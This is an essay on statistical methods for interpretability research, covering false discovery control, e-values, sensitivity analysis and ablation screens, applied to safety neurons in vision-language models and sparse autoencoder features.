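In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for safety neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. They first used probes to find candidate neurons, then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe prompts and measured how much this lowered the model's probability of starting a refusal. They applied BH at 5% to as many as 500 candidates at a time, and repeated the search twice with the confirmed neurons switched off. They confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text but only zero to nine for harmful images, which makes the image search a good place to look for weak effects.

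Two models had no confirmed visual neurons. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful images, so its result is uninformative. The result for Gemma-4-31B is more puzzling, because it refused over 90% of them and something in the model must therefore respond to harmful images.

Many small effects would explain this, and the test would be poor at detecting them. Li and colleagues divide each candidate's effect by the spread of effects among 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, so the null hypothesis is that a candidate behaves like an ordinary neuron. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little to refusal, the controls contribute too, and no candidate stands out. Using more prompts would not solve this, because real differences between neurons would remain in the spread among the controls.

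BH also slightly widens the contrast between text and images. Among 500 candidates, a neuron with a score of 3 passes only if the BH list contains at least 14 neurons. It would easily pass in most of the text searches but never in the image searches. A lower bound on the number of true findings could have helped here. If the tests were independent, 34 candidates with p-values below 0.05 would be enough to show that at least one effect was real, even if the BH list were empty. Li and colleagues do not report how many candidates had p-values below 0.05.

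Li and colleagues also removed whole directions from the activations, choosing those that best separate harmful from safe inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals of harmful images fell by 33 percentage points after they removed five directions and by 53 after fifty, but removing random directions also reduced refusals, by 11 points for five and 25 for fifty. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the reduction is 25 points for one direction, 22 for five and 28 for fifty. At least in this model, most of the visual effect could therefore lie along one direction that no single neuron represents. Li and colleagues instead conclude that visual safety is diffuse, because the unadjusted effect for images kept growing beyond five directions while the effect for text hardly did. The effect also grew between five and fifty directions in three other models, but they did not report results for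 random directions in those models.

The few visual neurons that the search found had strong effects, but only on images like those used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off one neuron reduced refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the same collection and had no effect on images from other sources. So the search gives some support to the idea of diffuse effects, mainly because of Gemma-4-31B, but does not establish it. Li and colleagues note that "diffuse" does not mean absent, and that their results do not show that all visual safety mechanisms are diffuse.

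### Prompts that differ in style as well as harm

The visual neurons probably failed to transfer because the harmful and safe images came from different collections. One collection supplied 82.5% of the harmful images, and three standard photograph collections supplied the safe ones. A neuron that responds to the look of a collection therefore passes the test as easily as one that responds to harm. Zhao and colleagues' harmful and ordinary prompts also come from different sources.

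More prompts make this problem worse. Suppose a neuron is one standard deviation more active on questions than on commands, and its activation doesn't otherwise depend on whether a prompt is harmful. If 60% of the harmful prompts are questions, compared with 40% of the benign ones, its average activation will be 0.2 standard deviations higher on the harmful prompts. With 2,000 prompts of each kind, the neuron easily passes BH. Testing the null hypothesis that the difference is at most 0.5 standard deviations would exclude this neuron. But if all the harmful prompts were questions and all the benign ones commands, the difference would be a full standard deviation, and the neuron would pass that test too.

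The filter on exam questions in *Tripwire* removes, for example, a neuron that responds to long prompts, if the exam questions are at least as long as the harmful requests. It cannot remove a neuron that responds to something found only in the harmful set, such as a particular way of phrasing requests.

Li and colleagues go further by pairing every image with the same neutral instruction, so the text is the same for harmful and safe images. They also try to separate refusal from harmful content by labelling prompts according to what the model does. However, they keep only harmful prompts that the model refused and safe prompts that it answered, so refusal and harm coincide perfectly in the remaining data. They discard the prompts needed to tell the two apart, which are the harmful ones that the model answered and the safe ones that it refused.

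Carlson's tweet experiment avoids the problem because each participant saw a randomly chosen version. Pairing harmful and benign prompts from a shared template comes close to random assignment, but the prompts will usually still differ somewhat in style. A sensitivity analysis estimates how large that difference would have to be to explain the results.

*Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (Lin and Fogarty, 2025) develops a sensitivity analysis for studies with several outcomes. Hidden bias is described by a number Γ, where Γ = 1 means there is none. For pairs of prompts, Γ = 2 would mean that some hidden property could as much as double the odds that a particular prompt in a pair is the harmful one.

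Take 200 pairs and a neuron that is more active on the harmful prompt in 160 of them:

| Γ | Most pairs expected from bias alone | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 133 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 150 | 1.6 |

The finding would survive hidden bias up to a Γ of almost 3 with a single test, and up to about 1.6 with a Bonferroni correction for a million neurons. If a reader could pick out the harmful prompt in nine pairs out of ten from style alone, Γ would be 9. Bias alone could then produce 180 such pairs, so the 160 would be no evidence for the finding. A sensitivity analysis therefore helps when the prompts are already well matched, but not when they come from two very different datasets.

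For this simple test, allowing for hidden bias is nearly the same as requiring a minimum effect. At Γ = 2, a neuron passes only if it is more active on the harmful prompt in clearly more than two thirds of pairs. If activations are normal and the two prompts in a pair are otherwise unrelated, its mean activation must be more than about 0.6 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts.

Lower bounds on the number of true findings can tolerate more hidden bias than claims about individual findings. Lin and Fogarty prove that the claim "at least one of these outcomes is affected" tolerates at least as much bias as a claim about any particular outcome, because a single pattern of bias would have to explain away all the outcomes at once. In a study of 3,469 people, they examined 21 possible long-term effects of childhood abuse. For four of these (alcohol, closeness to spouse, anger and agreeableness),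 they could conclude that at least two were real for any Γ (the limit on hidden bias) below 1.46. They could not conclude that any particular one of the four was real under that much bias. They chose these four after looking at the data, which simultaneous bounds allow.

The exact calculation searches over combinations of outcomes, and Lin and Fogarty applied it to at most 21 outcomes. A faster version calculates the largest possible p-value for each outcome separately and then applies closed testing. It remains valid and could handle a million neurons, but it loses the advantage of requiring a single bias to explain all the outcomes. For one group of four outcomes, the claim that at least two were real held for Γ up to 1.41 with the exact method and up to 1.32 with the faster one.

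## Screens that intervene on features

A feature can track a behaviour closely without influencing it. A screen that compares activations can therefore only give a lower bound on the number of features associated with the behaviour, and some or all of those features may do nothing to produce it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 146 features in GPT-2 Small that fire differently when the model fails a simple language task than when it succeeds. Holm's method makes it very likely that all 146 associations are real, but it doesn't show that the features cause the failures. To count causes, a researcher has to change the features and measure the effect on the output.

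### Strong associations with little effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compare the two kinds of evidence in four models, each with one sparse autoencoder. They used eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. For each task they tested how strongly each feature's activation is related to the probability of the right answer, and selected features with BH. They then ablated single features on new prompts and compared the effects with two predictions:

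- The probe prediction fits a straight line relating the answer's log-probability to the feature's activation at the last token. The slope gives the change to expect when the activation is removed.
- The gradient prediction uses one backward pass through the model, which shows how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each coordinate of the activations. Multiplying these sensitivities by the changes that ablation makes, and adding up, gives the expected effect.

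The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, leaving out ablations that had no effect:

| Model | Feature–task pairs selected | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 97% | 35% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe did worse partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. For about a third of the pairs in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no change, nearly always because the feature never fired at the last token, the only one the probe reads. That can't be the whole explanation, because it happened for only 4% of the pairs in Llama, and the probe was still usually wrong there.

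In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B assigns probability 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest association barely changes this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, despite changing the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration rather than evidence.

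The gap also affects which features a researcher would choose. Sets selected by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets selected by correlation, in every combination of model and task. They also outperformed sets chosen by the original selection method in three of the four models. However, the gradient prediction is reliable only for moderate changes. It failed for most pairs when Guo and colleagues raised a feature to five times its highest observed activation.

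### Why activations alone cannot settle the question

Guo and colleagues also prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention would do. Their simplest case has two prompts. For any direction perpendicular to the difference between the two sets of activations, there can be a second model whose later layers respond more strongly to movement in that direction. Both models give identical outputs on the two prompts, because the prompts' activations do not differ in that direction. But if a researcher pushes the activations that way, the models' outputs can diverge by any amount. Every correlation, t-test and probe gives the same result for both models, so none of them can show which effect is the true one.

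The observed differences among n prompts cover at most n − 1 directions. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, so each group covered at most ten of the thousands of directions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the covered directions.

This argument no longer applies when the prompts are numerous and varied enough to cover every direction, but correlated features are still a problem. Suppose two features are near-duplicates and the output depends only on the second. The first is still strongly associated with the output, however many prompts the researcher uses, but ablating it doesn't change the output. A lower bound from an activation screen would count both features.

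Researchers with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing gradients or running ablations. One backward pass per prompt gives the predicted effect of every feature, so a gradient screen takes little more compute than an activation screen. It could narrow millions of features to the candidates worth ablating.

### What an ablation screen counts

Ablation tests the right kind of effect, but as Enkhbayar points out, it does not remove the multiple-testing problem. It also matters what each test covers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word and tested whether this lowered the model's score for that word more than ablating control features of similar activity did. After BH correction at 5%, 178 of 208 tests were significant. Each test pooled all the single-word features in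 one layer, so 178 is the number of layers with a significant effect, and we don't know how many individual features had one.

Ablation can also miss features that matter. In the near-duplicate example, suppose the output depends on whichever of the two features is active. Removing either one changes nothing, so both are null, although removing both would change the output. Cho and colleagues found signs of such redundancy, and its extent varied between autoencoders. After ablation, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of features with one family of autoencoders, and for 62–71% with another family on the Gemma 2 models. A count of ablation effects therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

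### E-values as winnings from a bet

Each ablation needs its own run of the model, so researchers would like to check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. Ordinary p-values do not allow this, because each check is another chance of a false positive, but e-values do. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In that case it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

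*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains e-values as the wealth of someone who bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on each prompt and, in a separate run, ablates a control feature of similar activity. The null hypothesis is that ablating the feature does more damage than ablating the control at most half the time. The researcher starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of the current wealth on each prompt. Wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if ablating the feature does more damage and by 0.5 if ablating the control does. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the average wealth never rises above 1. If ablating the feature does more damage on 16 of 20 prompts, the wealth is 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 41.

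The e-BH procedure turns such e-values into a list. For K features and a level α, it works as follows:

1. sort the e-values from largest to smallest;
2. find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk);
3. list the features with the k largest e-values.

Here are five invented features, each tested on 20 prompts, with α = 10%, so that the threshold at rank k is 50/k:

| Rank k | Prompts on which the feature did more damage | E-value | Threshold | Reached? |
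|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 41.1 | 50 | no |
| 2 | 16 | 41.1 | 25 | yes |
| 3 | 15 | 13.7 | 16.7 | no |
| 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 12.5 | no |
| 5 | 10 | 0.06 | 10 | no |

The largest rank with a "yes" is 2, so e-BH lists two features. BH on ordinary p-values for the same counts would list three. E-values usually give somewhat less power than p-values when the number of prompts is fixed in advance.

In return, e-BH controls the FDR however the tests depend on each other. If the list has k entries, each has an e-value of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/K times that e-value. Each null feature on the list adds 1/k to the FDP, so the FDP is at most α/K times the sum of all the null e-values. Each null e-value averages at most 1, so their sum averages at most the number of null features, whatever the correlations. The FDR is therefore at most α times the share of features that are null. BH needs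 an assumption about dependence because p-values have no such property.

### Stopping whenever the results are clear

An e-process is a sequence of e-values that a researcher may stop at any time. The wealth in the betting example is an e-process, because no rule for when to leave a fair game can raise the average wealth above the starting stake. When the researcher stops, the current wealth for each feature is a valid e-value, so e-BH applies as before.

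*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) and *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) both stress one condition: each bet must be fair given everything the researcher has seen so far, including the results for other features. Suppose feature B has been tested on prompt 50 and feature A has not. If the two are correlated, B's result helps predict A's, and the researcher could stop just before the bet on A loses. Testing all features on a prompt before looking at any of the results prevents this.

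Weak effects need smaller stakes. If a feature does more damage than the control on 55% of prompts, staking half the wealth each time shrinks it in the long run, even though the effect is real. Staking a tenth makes it grow, but slowly. One of 89 features needs an e-value of 89/0.05 = 1,780 to get onto an e-BH list at 5% on its own. That typically takes about 40 prompts if the feature does more damage on 80% of them, and about 1,500 if it does so on 55%. With 24,576 features, the threshold is 276 times higher, but the number of prompts needed per feature rises by only about 75%.

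The larger screen still needs an enormous number of runs, so it helps to use them where they are most informative. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, use the e-values so far to choose which hypothesis to test next, and stop testing those already on the list. The method still controls the FDR, and later data never remove a hypothesis from the list. They tried it on joke ratings and watermarked text, but it would suit ablation well.

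Betting methods have already reduced the number of samples needed to measure single effects. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measures how much of GPT-2 Small's behaviour returns when a set of 13 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) is restored in a corrupted run. A betting method needed 102 samples to establish that the average recovery is at least 90%, while a simpler method that also allowed continuous monitoring needed 1,875.

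### Six features out of 89

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster by Khera at a 2026 ICML workshop, applies e-BH to an ablation screen. Khera built an e-process for each feature from paired ablations in GPT-2 Small. The model's task was to work out who receives something, as in "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". At a level of 5%, six of 89 candidate features passed, and five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with Gaussian decoys selected no features on the same data.

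That comparison is weak evidence about the quality of knockoffs. With a target of 5%, the knockoff rule lists either no features or at least 20, because it adds 1 to the number of features that score below their decoys. If only about six of the 89 matter, it will usually list none, even with perfect decoys. Knockoffs also test a different null hypothesis.

The same argument that gives BH users a confidence guarantee gives a modest lower bound on how many of the six findings are real. The FDP can reach 100% in at most 5% of studies, so at 95% confidence at least one of the six is real. It can reach 50% in at most 10% of studies, so at 90% confidence at least four are real. The actual e-values might support a higher bound, but the list shows only that each is at least 89/(0.05 × 6) ≈ 297. If all six were above 1,780, Bonferroni would establish all of them at 95% confidence.

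Khera also ran the procedure on a synthetic task with known answers, where it made no false discoveries over ten random seeds. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if a quarter of all runs contained a false discovery, ten clean runs in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The proof is a better reason to trust e-BH, but it requires valid e-values, and ten runs can catch only a gross mistake in building them.

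### A running count of features with an effect

The same e-values can yield a lower bound on the number of true findings. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, which merges two papers from 2025, proves that every method with FDR control is a form of closed testing with e-values. It assigns an e-value to each set of features, as evidence against the claim that none of them has an effect. The average of the features' own e-values will do, under any dependence. There are then two ways to use these e-values:

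- For FDR control, a list is acceptable if every set's e-value is at least 1/α times the share of the list that lies in that set.
- For a lower bound, closed testing works as it does with the Simes test, except that the local test rejects a set if its e-value is at least 1/α.

The first rule works because it also applies to the set of true nulls. The share of the list in that set is the FDP, so the FDP is at most α times an e-value whose average is at most 1.

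In the example with five features, the first rule accepts the top three as a list, one more than e-BH. Its condition is hardest to meet for the set of the last three features. That set contains one of the three listed features, so the required e-value is 10/3 ≈ 3.3, and the set's average of 4.7 exceeds it. The second rule requires an average of 10, so it does not reject this set, but it rejects every set of four or five features. Therefore, at 90% confidence, at most three of the five features are null and at least two have an effect.

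This bound can be positive even when e-BH lists nothing, whereas the Simes-based bound is positive only when BH lists something. With e-values of 45, 20, 10, 0 and 0, none reaches its e-BH threshold at 10%, but the average is 15, which exceeds the 10 needed to conclude at the 10% level that at least one effect is real. The bound still works poorly for many weak effects, because an average cannot reach 10 unless at least one e-value does. A thousand features with e-values of 3 would give a bound of zero.

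Multiplying e-values accumulates weak evidence much better. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) gives an algorithm for this, SeqE-Guard, for features that a researcher tests one after another. In the simplest case, where the researcher wants a count over all features tested so far, it works as follows:

1. after each new feature, multiply all the e-values that are still in play;
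2. if the product is at least 1/α, raise the lower bound by one and take the largest e-value out of play.

Suppose α = 5% and six features have e-values of 6, 0.5, 5, 8, 4 and 3, in that order. After the fourth, the product is 120, which is above 1/α = 20, so the bound rises to 1 and we remove the 8 from the product. The fifth brings the product to 60, so the bound rises to 2 and we remove the 6. The sixth brings it to 30, so the bound rises to 3. With 95% confidence, at least three of the six features have an effect, although e-BH at 5% would list none of them.

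Multiplying e-values requires each null e-value to average at most 1 given all the earlier ones, which fails when correlated features share prompts. In an ablation screen, a researcher can give each feature its own independent prompts. Every feature already needs a separate run on every prompt, so this adds only the extra prompts and one unmodified run on each. The tests are then independent by design, which also makes the simple counting bounds valid. In an activation screen, separate prompts would multiply the number of runs.

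The lower bound on the number of true findings can also be updated as data come in. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, prove that closed testing with e-processes at a fixed level is valid at all times simultaneously, provided the e-processes share a data history. Their theorem concerns individual findings, but the same argument covers counts. A researcher could therefore keep the highest lower bound reached so far, even if later data would give a smaller one.

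Nobody appears to have bounded the number of true findings in an ablation screen. Khera reports only the list that e-BH selects. Asiaee bounds the size of an effect, uses Bonferroni when scanning many components, and names FDR control with e-values as the next step.

### Passing a null control is not enough

Some researchers check a selection rule by giving it fake features that it should reject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) evaluates this check using autoencoders trained on two layers of each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It splits the text into separate parts for training the autoencoders, interpreting the features and testing the interpretations.

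Under the enrichment rule being tested, a feature passes if a particular word comes next more than four times as often when the feature is active as it does in general. That word is then the feature's concept. The test included four fake features for each of the four autoencoders: a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that almost never fires. The rule rejected all 16 fakes.

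They then took the 150 most enriched features from each autoencoder and ablated them on new text. A feature's concept counted as supported if ablation made the model worse at predicting that word, and clearly more so than at predicting other words (a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors). Each feature had up to three controls of similar activity with other concepts. After excluding features without enough data or a suitable control, 405 remained:

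| Model and layer | Features | Supported | Controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

Enrichment is clearly informative, since the controls almost never passed. But more than half of the features accepted by a rule that rejected all 16 fakes had no support from ablation. The fakes were too easy to reject, since even the noisy copies had lost most of the original's enrichment. None of them was a real feature that tracks a word without affecting its prediction, which is the false positive researchers have most reason to fear. Sixteen fakes is also a small sample, and a rule that accepted 15% of such fakes would still reject all 16 about 7% of the time.

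The features without support may still be relevant, because the ablation test might have missed their effects. As a check, the paper also ablated directions that should affect the concept word according to the model's gradients. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the directions that qualified as valid controls, and it supported 40% of the enriched features. In Pythia-410M, ablating the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. When features were instead activated where they are normally silent, 65% had support, and 70% had support from at least one of the two interventions.

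These results support a lower bound on the number of true findings, although the paper does not give one. About 182 of the 405 features (45%) passed the ablation test. About 10 would pass by chance alone, so the counting bound for independent tests is about 167 at 95% confidence. The features are not independent, since many share a concept, and the paper's confidence interval for the 45% is about three times as wide as independence would give. Tripling the bound's margin to match still leaves a bound of about 156. BH at 10% would list at least the same 182 features, so here the bound adds a minimum number of true findings to a list the researcher could have obtained anyway.
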